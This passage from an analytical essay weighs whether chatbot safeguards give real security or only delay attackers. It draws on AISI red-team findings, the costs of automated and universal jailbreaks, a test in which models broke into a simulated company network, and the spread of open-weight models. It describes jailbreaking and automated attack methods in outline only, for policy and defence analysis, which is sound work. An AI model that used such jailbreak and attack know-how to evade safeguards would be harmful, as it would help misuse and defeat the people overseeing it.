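Incident reports also leave out attacks that nobody noticed and those that a company chose not to disclose. Investigators may be unable to tell how an attacker found a malicious input, since text produced by an automated search can look like text that a person wrote. Not every case of misuse involves an attack. Timm and colleagues cite cases of individuals using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, and of states using them for hacking. AISI found that models sometimes answer malicious requests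 directly, so some of these users may not have needed a jailbreak.

Public impressions of how easily chatbots can be jailbroken are unreliable. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's red team, points out that social media makes jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look very hard. People post their successful jailbreaks, and companies prefer to publish tests that their defences passed.

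### Security or delay

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence works by making attacks require more resources than they are worth. On this view, the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is a real gain in security. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts, and most people who might misuse a chatbot are novices. A long search also gives the company time to notice and ban the account. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness.

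The opposing argument is that attacks will not remain this difficult. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. AISI's automated attack took months of research to develop but cost only a few hundred dollars to run. AI agents may soon do much of that research, as they already do for attacks on open models.

Recent hacking tests suggest that the price of skilled work can fall quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so for $168. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Breaking into a network also differs from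 jailbreaking a chatbot, but both require an attacker to form a guess, test it and learn from the failure. The newer models did this without human help.

An attacker can also avoid a well-defended model. FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok 4.5 at $24, so an attacker who wants help with hacking could try that model before spending thousands of dollars on Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models limit the protection further. In December 2025, AISI estimated that they were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, strong safeguards on a new closed model keep a dangerous ability from determined attackers for less than a year, because by then an open model will have the same ability and its users will be able to remove any safeguards.

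Raising the cost of an attack therefore deters some attackers more than others. It can stop a fraudster permanently, because a fraud that loses money is not worth repeating. A $330 cost would not deter somebody who wants to build a biological weapon. Against that person, the defence relies on the expertise an attack still requires, on account bans, and on the lack of an equally capable model without safeguards. Cheaper automated attackers reduce the expertise required, and better open-weight models give the attacker such a model.

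AISI accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse and calls the delay they create an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to strengthen rules and prepare for the new abilities. For hacking, a few months may be enough to repair many of the weaknesses a new model can find. Preparing for biological attacks could take much longer, so the same delay would give less protection against them.
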